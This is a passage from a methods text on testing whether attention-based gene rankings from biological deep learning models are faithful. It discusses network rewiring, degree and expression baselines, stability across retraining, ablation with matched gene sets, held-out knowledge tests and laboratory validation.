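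After rewiring the network as in the studies of active modules, the researcher recomputes any input features that describe the original network and retrains the model. Rewiring may still leave some of the biology in place. Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, shuffled the edges of a network for T-cell signalling and found similar enrichment for known regulators in the shuffled networks. The real network was among the most enriched only after they corrected the scores with control inputs. The shuffled networks still resembled the original slightly, and those with similar enrichment resembled it most. The shuffled networks also tended to predict less well, so a difference in enrichment can reflect a poorer model as well as the loss of particular edges.

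Baselines need no additional training. A researcher ranks the same genes by degree, mean expression, variance and number of annotations, and runs the same enrichment test on each ranking. Using only the ranks keeps the normalized enrichment scores comparable. The stronger version asks, as Kendiukhov did, whether attention improves a prediction that already uses the baselines:

$$\log\frac{P(g \in S)}{1-P(g \in S)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log d_g + \beta_2 m_g + \beta_3 v_g + \gamma s_g$$

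Here $S$ is the disease gene set, and $d_g$, $m_g$, $v_g$ and $s_g$ are gene $g$'s degree, mean expression, variance and incoming attention. If including $s_g$ does not raise the AUROC for genes left out of the fit, attention adds no detectable information about the gene set. A ranking that fails this test can still be faithful, because some disease genes really are hubs or have high expression, and it may be reasonable for a model to rely on them.

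Another control is to retrain the model with different random starting weights and different subsets of patients, then report how often each gene reaches the top 50. The overlap between runs can be compared with chance, since two random lists of 50 from 5,000 genes share only 0.5 genes on average. Averaging over runs gives a more stable ranking, but that ranking no longer describes any single model. Stability is also weak evidence of learning, since P-NET's scores were stable even with shuffled labels.

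Ablation is the only control in the table that tests faithfulness directly. The researcher sets the top 50 genes to a neutral value in patients the model has not seen, and measures the change in its output. The same test should be run on many other sets of 50 genes with similar degree, expression and variance. Suppose the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.82 without the top genes and to 0.89 without random ones. If it also falls to 0.82 without matched genes, the model depends on hubs or highly expressed genes in general, and the attention ranking has not identified anything more specific. The output measured has to be the prediction that the ranking is supposed to explain, as in Shin and colleagues' test of GATT, rather than the attention weights. As in other removal tests, correlated genes can make up for the missing ones, and the altered samples may be unrealistic. Repeating the test with different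 neutral values, such as the average or another patient's values, helps to reveal the second problem.

A test on held-out knowledge removes the links between a disease and some of its known genes from everything the model receives, including edges, features and labels, and checks where those genes rank. A stricter version uses only databases from before a certain date and tests genes that researchers linked to the disease later. The model's ranking should beat rankings by degree and by number of earlier publications, to rule out study bias. This bias is also the test's main weakness, because a little-studied gene that ranks high may be a correct prediction that nobody has examined. Features from a language model can also leak later findings into the test if the language model's training text is more recent than the cut-off date.

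In a laboratory test, researchers choose top-ranked genes and matched lower-ranked ones before seeing any results, change the activity of each in relevant cells, and measure an outcome connected with the disease. For Alzheimer's disease, this could be the survival of neurons or the build-up of a harmful protein. The number of other genes that change their expression would be a poor outcome to measure, since Kendiukhov's results show that this number depends strongly on which genes vary easily. Cost usually limits such tests to a few genes, and cells in a dish lack much of what happens in a patient over decades. A gene can also show no effect because other genes compensate for it. Even a clear effect is evidence about the gene's role in the disease, not about the model, which may have ranked the gene highly without using it in its predictions.
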